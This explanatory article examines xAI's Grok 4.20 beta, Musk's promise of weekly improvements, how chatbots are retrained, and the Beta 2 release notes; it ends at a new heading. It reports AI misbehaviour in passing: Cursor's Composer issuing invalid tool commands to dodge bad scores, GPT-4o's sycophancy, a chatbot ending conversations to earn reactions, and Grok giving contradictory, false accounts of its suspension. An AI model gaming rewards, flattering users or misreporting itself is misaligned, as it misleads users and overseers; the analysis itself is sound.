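# Grok 4.20's weekly updates and the Beta 2 release

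## Grok 4.20 and the promise of weekly improvements

Grok 4.20 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer is xAI, an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 with eleven researchers. On 17 February 2026, Musk opened the model to the public as a beta, an unfinished version for users to try. On his social network, X, he promised weekly improvements, with notes on what had changed. He wrote the name as "Grok 4.2", which refers to the same model.

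Grok is the name of both xAI's series of models and the chatbot that runs on them. The chatbot is available at grok.com, inside X, and in apps for iPhones and Android phones. xAI opened it to a first group of testers in November 2023 and has replaced the underlying model several times since, including with Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 that November. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, two weeks before the Grok 4.20 beta, and the business later traded as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceXSI.

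### Weights, training and prompts

A model's output depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training begins with a long run in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including how closely it follows instructions and what tone it uses.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of that model, contains an example of post-training. xAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and has its weights shifted towards the kind of answer that scores well. The aim was to adjust Grok's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment (roughly, how well its conduct matches what its developer intends). No answer key exists for qualities like these, so xAI had other AI models do the scoring, which allowed it to score answers in very large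 numbers.

A developer can also change a chatbot's answers without training the model or changing its weights, by rewriting the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation, and the model takes both as input.

In a public beta, users can choose to try an unfinished version of software while the developer is still changing it. Developers publish release notes with a new version to list what has changed. These notes are especially useful for a chatbot because its answers can vary even when the chatbot has not changed, so a user who gets a better answer than before cannot tell from that alone whether there has been an update.

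### The announcement of 17 February

Musk announced a "release candidate (public beta)" of Grok 4.2 in a post reproduced in King of Computer Media's *Musk officially announced that the public beta version of Grok 4.2 is online* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site. He told users that they had to "select it specifically" and that "Critical feedback is appreciated". He promised "improvements every week with release notes" because, "Unlike prior versions of Grok, 4.2 is able to learn rapidly".

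The label is slightly odd, because in software a release candidate normally comes after the beta, and the developer ships it as final unless someone finds a serious fault. "Beta" better describes a model due to change every week.

Musk's last sentence combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Grok 4.20 can learn in a way that earlier versions could not. Only technical information from xAI could establish this, and Musk gave none in the post.
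- xAI will update the model every week. Anyone with a list of dates can check this.
- Every update will be an improvement. Checking this takes the same test, under the same conditions, on the model before and after the update.
- xAI will publish notes each time. It is easy to see whether notes exist, and much harder for an outsider to know whether they are complete.

Musk joined these claims with the word "so", as if the weekly schedule followed from the ability to learn. Even if every update arrived on time, that would not prove a new kind of learning, because a company with enough staff and computers can retrain or reconfigure a chatbot every week by familiar methods. Fast learning also does not guarantee improvement, since training a model on new material can damage skills it already had.

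Some people read more into the post than Musk had written. King of Computer Media called rapid learning an "architecture", a word Musk had not used and which in this field means the arrangement of a model's internal parts. A contributor to Product Hunt, a site where people present and discuss new software, concluded that the weights "aren't static after launch". That may be true in the sense that xAI could replace the weights from time to time. But it may also suggest a model that updates its own weights as people talk to it, which Musk's wording doesn't establish. "Learn" could just as well describe a process in which xAI's staff gather the criticism, train a new version and replace the old one.

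The same contributor quoted a larger forecast by Musk that the model would be "about an order of magnitude smarter and faster than Grok 4" by the end of the beta, which he expected the following month. Unlike speed, "smarter" has no unit, so the forecast of a tenfold gain in intelligence cannot be checked as stated. Musk also compared the model with Grok 4 rather than Grok 4.1, which users already had. Beta 2, the 3 March update covered in BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2*, made five much smaller changes, which concerned instructions, the model's false claims about its own abilities, scientific notation, image search and image display.

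### Access and the four agents

The beta was optional. Users who did not select Grok 4.2 from the menu kept their existing model and avoided any faults in the new one. xAI would therefore get feedback from people curious enough to seek out a beta, whose complaints might differ from those of the average user.

Musk did not mention a subscription in the post. A month later, on 19 March, the Grok account on X advertised the model as available to "SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers globally", in a post quoted by LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026). SuperGrok is xAI's paid plan, and Premium+ is a paid tier of X. The March post does not establish whether anyone could select the model without paying on the first day.

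That post also said that four agents analyse each question and debate it with one another. Each agent is an instance of a language model that works on the task with some independence. In the version for software developers, which xAI's *Multi Agent* documents as of November 2026, a leader agent draws the discussion together and writes the answer, and the user normally does not see what the other agents wrote. Developers can choose four or sixteen agents. xAI recommends sixteen for deep research but warns that they use far more tokens, the small pieces of text by which the company bills.

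In many accounts, the chatbot's four agents are named Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. In the Product Hunt account, Harper does research, Benjamin handles logic and code, and Lucas supplies unusual ideas. A guide by the software vendor Verdent traces the names to community sources, so they are less certain than the basic design.

In July 2025, xAI had already released a "heavy" version of Grok 4 that used multiple agents on especially hard problems, for $300 a month, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines, and Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4 percent. Grok 4.20 made a team of agents available to subscribers on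 cheaper plans too.

The debate among Grok 4.20's agents is not learning in the sense Musk promised, because the agents start afresh with each question and their debate doesn't change the model's weights. The design may explain why Grok 4.20 answered some questions better than its predecessors at launch, but not why it should be better a week later.

### A late arrival

Musk had expected the model much sooner. "Grok 4.20 is coming out in 3 or 4 weeks", he wrote on 7 December 2025, in a post quoted in *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.20 release in 3-4 weeks* (Çelebi, 2025). That meant between 28 December and 4 January. The beta opened on 17 February, more than six weeks after the later date. His next forecast was shorter-term and proved correct. *Elon Musk announces launch of Grok 4.20 this week* (Abdul, 2026) reported on 16 February that the release was only days away.

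King of Computer Media reported a rumour that extreme cold and construction accidents at xAI's data centre in Memphis had caused the delay. Some version of the model was running by the start of December. Users had noticed an unidentified entrant in Alpha Arena, a simulated stock-trading contest between AI models that uses real market prices, and it turned out to be Grok 4.20. Çelebi reported that it made a 12 percent profit on a starting sum of $10,000, while models from OpenAI and Google lost money.

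That result became part of the publicity for the model, but it is weak evidence because luck can easily outweigh skill in a two-week contest. The reported figures also conflict. King of Computer Media gave the profit as 12.11 percent and the closing balance as $12,193, which would be a gain of nearly 22 percent.

Six-week delays are fairly common in software, but this one is relevant to the February promise of weekly improvements because a weekly schedule leaves far less room for delay than a single release date.

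### Earlier promises and practices

Musk's phrase "unlike prior versions" invites a comparison with xAI's own history, and there are two close precedents.

The older promise dates from Grok's first appearance. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), published on 3 November, xAI called the chatbot "a very early beta product" with two months of training and told readers to "expect it to improve rapidly with each passing week with your help". That help would come from a limited number of users in the United States, who could join a waiting list and give feedback before a wider release. xAI was therefore already offering a beta, asking for feedback and promising weekly improvement more than two years before Grok 4.20. In 2023 it did not promise release notes or claim that the model had any special ability to learn, and it said new features would come in "the coming months".

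xAI did have recent progress to point to. Its prototype, Grok-0, had solved 39.7 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, and Grok-1, the model behind the first chatbot, solved 63.2 percent. On a set of school mathematics problems the gain was smaller, from 56.8 to 62.9 percent. But these figures compare two models from before the launch. They show that xAI could build a better model within months, and they are no measure of how a chatbot already in use changes from one week to the next.

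The second precedent is more recent and better documented. Between 1 and 14 November 2025, before it announced Grok 4.1, xAI sent preliminary builds of the model to a growing share of its users on grok.com, X and the phone apps. It called this a "silent rollout" because users did not know they were talking to a new model. Throughout the rollout, xAI ran blind pairwise comparisons on this live traffic, in which a judge picked the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote each. The new model beat the one it was to replace 64.78 percent of the time.

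Almost two wins for every loss is a substantial margin if the sample was large, but xAI did not give the number of comparisons in the announcement or explain how it counted ties. A win also need not mean that the answer was more accurate. People may prefer an answer for its warmth or layout, and xAI had trained Grok 4.1 with style and personality in mind.

Three months before Musk announced weekly improvements, the silent rollout showed that xAI could give real users successive builds of a model within two weeks and measure their reactions. It is less clear whether Grok 4.1 learned from those users. xAI described the builds as "preliminary", which implies that the model was still changing, but did not say that it used the results of the comparisons in training. Some later accounts say that xAI used feedback from the rollout to refine the model, which is plausible but goes beyond what the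 company wrote.

xAI's own announcements are evidence against Musk's claim if he meant that the company had never before improved a released Grok quickly and with its users' help. He may instead have meant that something inside Grok 4.20 was different, which neither precedent rules out, but his post offers no evidence for that. The clearest change from 2023 and 2025 was that xAI promised to publish release notes each week. In November 2025, it had included users in a trial without their knowledge.

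## How a chatbot can be changed every week

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, such as a system prompt, search tools, saved details about the user, and the code that displays text and pictures. Improving any part of this software can improve the answers, so a chatbot can get better from week to week while the model's weights stay the same.

Whether such changes count as learning depends on the definition. Continual learning means updating a system repeatedly on new material while trying to keep what it already knows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that older research mostly took this to mean changing a model's weights in a separate training stage before release. The survey also covers updates to prompts, memory and libraries of reusable skills outside the model. Under a definition this broad, Musk's statement that Grok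 4.20 could "learn rapidly" would fit almost any kind of update.

### Five routes of change

| Route | What goes in | What changes | Typical speed | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates during use | The conversation itself | Some of the weights, while the chatbot is running | Seconds to minutes | Answers that drift without a new version |
| Periodic post-training | Ratings, failures and model answers from many conversations | The whole set of weights, which the developer replaces | Hours to weeks | A shift in many answers at once, sometimes on unrelated topics |
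| System prompt edits | New instructions from staff | The text in front of every conversation | Minutes to hours | A sudden change in one kind of behaviour |
| Tools and display code | New software | Search, image viewers and formatting | Hours to days | A new or repaired feature, often with similar wording in the answers |
| Retrieval and memory | Documents, web pages or notes about the user | The text that the model receives with a question | Immediate, once the system exists | Newer facts, or personal details from an earlier conversation |

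Updating a model's weights during use comes closest to the popular idea of a machine that learns from every conversation. Researchers have built systems that do this, using a method called test-time training. Hou and colleagues consider persistence the key feature. A model may answer better if it spends longer on a question or compares several attempts, but the system usually remains unchanged for the next question.

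If a public chatbot updated its weights in this way and all users shared one set, a single user's false or malicious messages could affect everyone's answers. If each user had a separate set, the developer would have to store and run a very large number of variants. Periodic post-training avoids these problems because staff can inspect the material before training and test the new weights before release.

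Editing the system prompt is much quicker, and staff can undo the edit just as quickly. Prompt edits work best for behaviour that an instruction can describe, such as answer length or when to search. They cannot give the model a skill its weights do not support, and a new instruction may conflict with an old one.

Some faults are in the code around the model. If a chatbot shows one picture instead of three, the model may have requested all three and the display code may have dropped two. Fixing that code improves the product without retraining the model. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights either. It finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so a model whose training ended months ago can answer a question about this morning's news.

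An outsider can narrow down why an answer changed by asking again in a new conversation with search and memory switched off. If the change persists, possible causes still include an update to the weights or to the system prompt, and the answers alone rarely show which of the two it was.

### A weekly post-training cycle

OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI, have described their update processes in some detail. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after withdrawing a version of ChatGPT. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the behaviour of its users. Updating a chatbot weekly would involve much the same steps.

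The developer first collects ratings and failures. Some users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and others write complaints. Indirect signals are more common, such as a user rephrasing the question, giving up, or copying the answer. Cursor records whether the user keeps the model's edits and whether the next message expresses dissatisfaction.

Staff or software then select the data. They remove spam and duplicates, decide which complaints describe a real fault, and turn what remains into training material, which may be a better answer for the model to imitate or a score for an answer it has already given. Selection can introduce new faults. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score by issuing an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail, and training reinforced this behaviour. Cursor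 stopped it by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which xAI used on Grok 4.1, they train it using scores for its own answers. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them in one updated model.

Before releasing a new version, the developer tests it for regressions, which are failures at things the previous version could do. OpenAI uses test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, runs safety tests, and has experts spend time talking to the model. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through several sets of coding tests and releases it only if its scores have not dropped significantly.

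The developer then runs an A/B test on live traffic, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing the results with those of users who still have the old one. xAI's blind comparisons during the silent rollout of Grok 4.1 served a similar purpose. In one A/B test, Cursor found that users kept 2.28 percent more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. If the results are good, the developer moves everyone to the new version but keeps the old weights in case it has to switch back.

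All this fits easily into a week. Cursor can complete its cycle in about five hours, including the tests, and release several versions of Composer in a day. For an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. By contrast, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a little under a year, or roughly one every ten weeks.

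Coding suits a fast cycle unusually well because Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, and whether they keep the code is a fairly good sign of its quality. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never find out that the answer was wrong. Even in coding, the signals can be misleading. Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so training made it ask more clarifying questions and put off risky edits. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the scoring.

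By July 2026, xAI had acquired Cursor and trained its next model, Grok 4.5, alongside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is not evidence that xAI used Cursor's method to train Grok 4.20 five months earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can damage a model's existing skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many different answers, so an adjustment that corrects one kind of answer can make another worse. The developer wants a low error rate across everything the model has learned, but the latest training data may cover only the latest problem.

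Weekly updates would repeat this risk about fifty times a year. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as models with one to seven billion weights went through successive rounds of fine-tuning. The larger of these models lost more. In other experiments, training on a sequence of new tasks also weakened instruction following and safety. But some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped applying it to the task.

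Traditional remedies for forgetting include mixing old examples into the new training data, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and reserving separate parts of the model for new ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning across instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic tasks, and taught the new task at least as well. They attributed the advantage to on-policy data, which are answers freshly written by the model being trained. Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model is already inclined to give, so it can improve them with less disruption to the model's other skills.

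*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends keeping the new model close to the original. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible output and grows as those probabilities differ more. A developer can subtract a penalty for this divergence from the training score, but a very strong penalty would prevent the model from learning much.

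Another proposed remedy, merging, combines the weights of the models from before and after training to try to keep the strengths of both. It did not reduce forgetting in the experiments in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), even when only two models were combined.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested something closer to a model that keeps absorbing news. They trained a small Qwen3 model, with four billion weights, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats. In another, it included 24 varied examples for each fact, made up of rewordings, questions and consequences.

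After teaching the model a twentieth fact, the researchers tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1 percent of the questions correctly after the repetitive training and 46 percent after the varied training. A follow-up experiment showed that the data for the later facts made the difference. The model correctly answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about an earlier fact when the researchers taught it ten later facts with varied examples, and 8 or 9 percent when they used repetitive data. How they had taught the earlier fact had no clear effect.

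For a weekly cycle, this suggests that poor training data in one week can make the model lose what it gained in previous weeks. The percentages would not carry over to Grok, because the tested model was small and the researchers added one fact at a time with no old examples mixed in. But the best result was still below half, and an attempt to keep successive updates from overlapping did not clearly improve it. When the researchers put the fact in the prompt instead, the original model scored 91 percent, although under more lenient marking. Retrieval is therefore often safer than training for adding new facts.

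Changing the weights also makes earlier tests out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this the main drawback of continual learning in a released model, ahead of computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one set of weights. A developer who replaces the weights every week must repeat those checks each time or rely on results for a model that users no longer have.

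### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that 5 percent of a chatbot's answers contain a certain error and an update reduces this to 4 percent. To detect the difference, the developer gives the old version to one random group and the new version to another, then counts the errors. A standard approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group, n, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

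Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.05 and 0.04. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so an update with no effect would still produce an apparent difference in one test out of twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. The test needs about 6,700 conversations per group, with around 340 errors in the old group and 270 in the new one.

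Rare errors require far more conversations. To distinguish a rate of 2 in 100,000 from a rate of 1 in 100,000, each group needs about 2.35 million. Even then, the developer would expect only 47 errors in one group and about 24 in the other. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test of a deployed chatbot in which each version received at least one million prompts. One million is plenty for detecting common faults, but less than half of what this example requires.

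These totals include only conversations in which the error could occur. If one conversation in fifty contains an equation, a developer testing equations would need about 335,000 conversations per group to find 6,700 with equations. Someone must also check the answers. Another AI model can do most of this work, but its mistakes then affect the count.

Small weekly gains are hard to confirm. Detecting a fall from 5 to 4.9 percent would take about 740,000 conversations per group. Ten such gains would bring the rate down to 4 percent, a change that a test with 6,700 conversations per group could detect. It therefore makes sense to compare each new version with one from a couple of months earlier as well as with last week's.

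The same arithmetic applies to preferences. Grok 4.1 was preferred about 65 percent of the time, and fewer than a hundred independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish a preference that strong from an even split. A preference of 51 percent would take nearly 20,000. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer who runs one test a week at the 5 percent significance level should expect two or three a year even if none of the updates has any effect, and more if each test covers several measures.

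### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large sample does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in reinforcement learning. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

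Some invented scores show how this can happen. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90 percent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training shifts the model towards flattery even if no one intended it. OpenAI did not give its actual weights.

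*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating records how a person feels just after reading an answer. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan may press thumbs-up at once and regret the plan a month later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

OpenAI had run most of the checks in the weekly cycle described above. The new model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive results. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

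OpenAI used two of the routes in the table for the repair. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to describe the known limitations of future updates, even those it considered minor.

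*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a milder case of the same problem. The researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from users. A version that put moderate weight on these reactions received 9.7 percent more of them than the original. The version that put the most weight on them received 28 percent more and would have looked best by reaction count alone, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The largest increases came in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship advice, and the researchers concluded that the signal mainly affected the model's personality.

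### What xAI disclosed, and the "Rapid Learning Architecture"

xAI has disclosed enough to show that it used ordinary post-training, but not how it produced the weekly updates. In the model's safety document, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could be users' ratings or the judgements of paid reviewers. xAI does not mention rapid learning or weekly updates in the document.

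xAI had previously credited users with helping it update Grok quickly. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025, including praise of Adolf Hitler, xAI said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the millions of users on X allowed it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". The statement describes staff finding faults through public use and then correcting them. It concerns an earlier model than the one Musk contrasted with "prior versions" in February 2026.

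Several websites nevertheless describe a special "Rapid Learning Architecture" in Grok 4.20. A version of the phrase appeared on the day of Musk's announcement in BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by a shop that sells Tesla accessories. The post cites the announcement as its source for "a new rapid-learning architecture", although Musk did not use the word "architecture". Further down, it says more cautiously that the weekly schedule "suggests" continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning.

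Later articles dropped this caution. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* capitalizes the phrase and uses it as the name of a system that continuously updates the model from real-world use. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) states outright that xAI "introduced the Rapid Learning Architecture". No known xAI document has that name, and these articles do not point to one.

On the website Aigazine, Mordi wrote that Grok 4.20 goes through a weekly cycle of "deploy, collect, learn, and validate", with an A/B test before each release. Mordi credited an online commentator called tetsuo for information about the model and cited no document from xAI. There is no known primary source for this cycle either. The account is plausible because the cycle is close to what OpenAI and Cursor do, but that similarity also means it would not be a new kind of learning.

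BASENOR and Mordi also exaggerated the contrast with other companies. BASENOR described competing models as static systems that receive major updates every six to twelve months. But OpenAI had updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks, and Cursor's cycle is five hours.

### Training on users' conversations

xAI's terms gave it permission to collect the material for such a cycle. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 10 April, people who were logged in could choose whether the company used their conversations to improve its products and train its models. Where xAI offered Grok without an account, anyone using it that way granted the company full rights to train on the conversation, as far as the law allowed.

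The same clause was already in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 9 June. A later version had replaced those terms by the time the beta opened. *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, an article from Visualping, a service that tracks changes to websites, lists changes in November 2025 concerning legal disputes and Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, but none concerning training. The choice for logged-in users therefore very probably applied in February and March 2026. It was still there in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October.

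Under a separate clause, anyone who sent xAI a suggestion or other feedback assigned all rights in it to the company, which could use it for any purpose. That clause did not offer the choice that applied to conversations. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes the privacy policy, under which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could count as feedback and xAI could use it to develop and improve the service.

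These terms did not cover Grok inside X, where X's own terms applied. In a notice quoted by AARP, an American organisation for older people, X told users that it might use their posts and their "interactions, inputs and results" with Grok for training and fine-tuning. Users could refuse by clearing a box in their privacy settings. BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a guide last checked in June 2026, says that training on Grok conversations was also on by default. xAI's terms say that users could choose, but do not give the default.

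Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six leading American companies feed users' messages back into their models. But permission to train on conversations does not establish how much xAI used or how soon. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on their openness, gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing which usage data went into its models. According to the Grok 4.20 system card, xAI used some production data, meaning data from its running services, to train the model to refuse harmful requests. xAI did not say whether any of that data came from beta testers.

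## Beta 2: following instructions and describing its own abilities

xAI released Beta 2 on 3 March 2026, two weeks after it had opened the public beta. According to BASENOR, the Grok account on X published the release note at 06:09 UTC. The note had five items:

- better instruction following
- fewer capability hallucinations, which are false statements by the model about what it can or cannot do
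- better scientific text in LaTeX, a notation for writing formulas
- more precise triggering of image search
- more reliable display of several images in one answer

BASENOR and LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* describe the same five items, and neither reports a figure from the note. Users could learn from an item such as "instruction following" where xAI had been working, but not how often Grok ignored instructions before or after the update, or whether xAI had changed the weights, the system prompt or other software.

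LatestLY wrote that capability hallucinations had fallen "significantly". BASENOR credited Grok's four agents with catching false claims before users see them. But it also dated the four agents to the launch of the Grok 4.20 series, so their presence alone cannot explain an improvement in March. The agents might also fail to catch a false claim about Grok's tools if all four have the same wrong information.

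### Instruction following

The simplest instructions are explicit constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a word to avoid. A program can check many of these without understanding the subject.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants exactly two sentences, fewer than 30 words, and no use of the word "scatter". The model answers: "Sunlight contains every colour. Air molecules scatter blue light far more strongly than red, so blue reaches our eyes from all parts of the sky." The answer has two sentences and 25 words, but it uses "scatter". It scores 67 percent if the test gives a mark for each constraint, but zero if an answer must meet every constraint to count. Published results can therefore look very different depending on the scoring method.

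The program also needs exact rules. If it searches only for the whole word "scatter", an answer with "scatters" will pass, although the user would probably object. It would also give full marks to a completely wrong explanation of the blue sky, as long as it was short, had two sentences and avoided the forbidden word.

Small gains in how often a model meets each constraint matter more when users give detailed instructions. A model that meets each constraint 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them in 73 percent of prompts with three constraints and 35 percent of prompts with ten. If it improves to 95 percent, those figures rise to 86 and 60 percent. Failures tend to cluster in difficult prompts, so the real figures would differ.

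A user's instructions sometimes conflict with the system prompt, for example when the system prompt tells the model to keep its answers brief and the user asks for a long essay. Developers generally train models to follow the system prompt over the user on matters such as safety, but to treat its style instructions as defaults that the user can override. A model that refuses a user's request can therefore be following instructions correctly, and a test based only on the user's message would wrongly count the refusal as a failure.

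Instructions can also lose their effect during a long conversation, a problem known as drift. The model receives the earlier messages again each time it answers, so by the fiftieth answer a request from the first message may be a single line among many thousands of words. A lapse also makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. If one answer runs too long and the user doesn't object, the next is likely to be long as well. Some apps drop or summarise old messages to save computing, which may remove the instruction. Even a model that obeys a standing instruction in 99 percent of its replies has only a 61 percent chance of obeying it in fifty replies in a row.

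Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a product page for developers, describes the model as having "strict prompt adherence" and a context window (the most text it can take in at once) of 2 million tokens. A window that large makes an early instruction less likely to drop out, but the model can still fail to follow an instruction inside the window. The adherence claim comes from a seller and applies to a version that Google released on 14 April, six weeks after Beta 2.

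One way post-training can improve instruction following is through reinforcement learning. Constraints that a program can check are convenient for this because the program can score huge numbers of answers with little computation. Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about the sky, which meet three, two, two and one of the three constraints. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33, with an average of 0.67. In one common method, training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely, so here the first answer becomes more likely and the last less likely. If the developer gave credit only for meeting all three constraints, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and training would discourage the answers that met two constraints as strongly as the answer that met one.

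Developers usually add a separate score for quality, since the model could otherwise learn to write useless answers that obey every constraint. They can reduce drift by training on long conversations in which an early instruction still applies near the end. They can also address conflicts by including examples in which the system prompt and the user disagree.

xAI had a suitable method available. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company lists "verifiable rewards", which are scores that a program can check, among the methods it used in post-training. That document covers the previous model, and xAI may not have used the same method for Beta 2.

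### Claiming too much and claiming too little

In a capability hallucination, a chatbot wrongly claims or denies having an ability. For example, it may offer to email a summary when it has no email tool, or say it cannot search the web when a search tool is available.

BASENOR's definition covers only the first of these. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any claim to "capabilities or limits that it actually lacks". It also includes promises that a chatbot cannot plausibly keep, such as keeping the user's information private.

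An update that makes a chatbot claim fewer abilities it lacks may also make it deny more abilities it has. Suppose a test covers 25 abilities that a chatbot has and 25 that it lacks. Before an update, the chatbot falsely claims 10 of the abilities it lacks and denies 2 of those it has. Afterwards, it falsely claims 4 and denies 8. Capability hallucinations, as BASENOR defines them, have fallen by 60 percent, but the chatbot still makes 12 errors. The denials are also harder to notice than the false claims, because a user who believes a feature doesn't exist has no reason to try it.

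LatestLY confused capability hallucinations with factual ones when it described the improvement as fewer cases of "plausible but incorrect information". A wrong date for a battle is a factual hallucination, which a reader can check in an encyclopedia. In a capability hallucination, a chatbot wrongly describes what it can do. A claim that it can send an email, for example, may be true for one user and false for another, because it depends on the app and the user's account, and the answer can change from week to week.

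### Why models misdescribe themselves

A language model has no built-in way to inspect the software around it. It describes itself the same way it writes any other text, using patterns in its training data and the contents of the prompt.

Much of the training text is out of date. xAI added image understanding to Grok in October 2024, so articles from the chatbot's first year correctly describe it as unable to interpret pictures. A later model trained on those articles may wrongly describe itself the same way. The training text also includes answers from other chatbots, and a model may repeat their self-descriptions as its own.

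The system prompt could correct these errors, but it is often incomplete. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually give a model a list of its tools but almost never specify whether it will run again after answering. Without that information, the model's answer about whether it can do something tomorrow is a guess.

An accurate description of Grok's abilities also depends on the app. People can use the same Grok model at grok.com, inside X, on a phone or through another company's program, and each may offer different tools. If xAI writes one description for all of them, it will be inaccurate for some.

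Frequent updates also make it harder to keep a model's description of itself accurate. The system prompt lacks information about a new feature until someone adds it, and the weights lack it until the next round of training. A developer who changes a chatbot every week has to update that description just as often.

Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out what it can do. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) points out that a model may describe its abilities differently each time someone asks it the same question.

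A related problem appeared in August 2025, when Grok gave conflicting explanations of its own suspension. X had briefly suspended the chatbot's account on 11 August, and users later asked Grok why. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) quotes an answer in which Grok attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes two other answers. In one, Grok attributed the suspension to X's rules on hateful conduct and to replies that people had seen as antisemitic. In the other, it denied that it had been suspended and called the screenshot of the suspension a fake.

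In a post that The Hill quoted, Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He had an interest in playing the incident down and did not explain the error. But Grok's answers contradicted one another, so at least some of them were false whatever the real reason for the suspension. Users had asked about an event, so this was not a capability hallucination. The cause was probably similar, though, with the model producing a plausible explanation without access to the relevant records.

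### A promise to send a reminder

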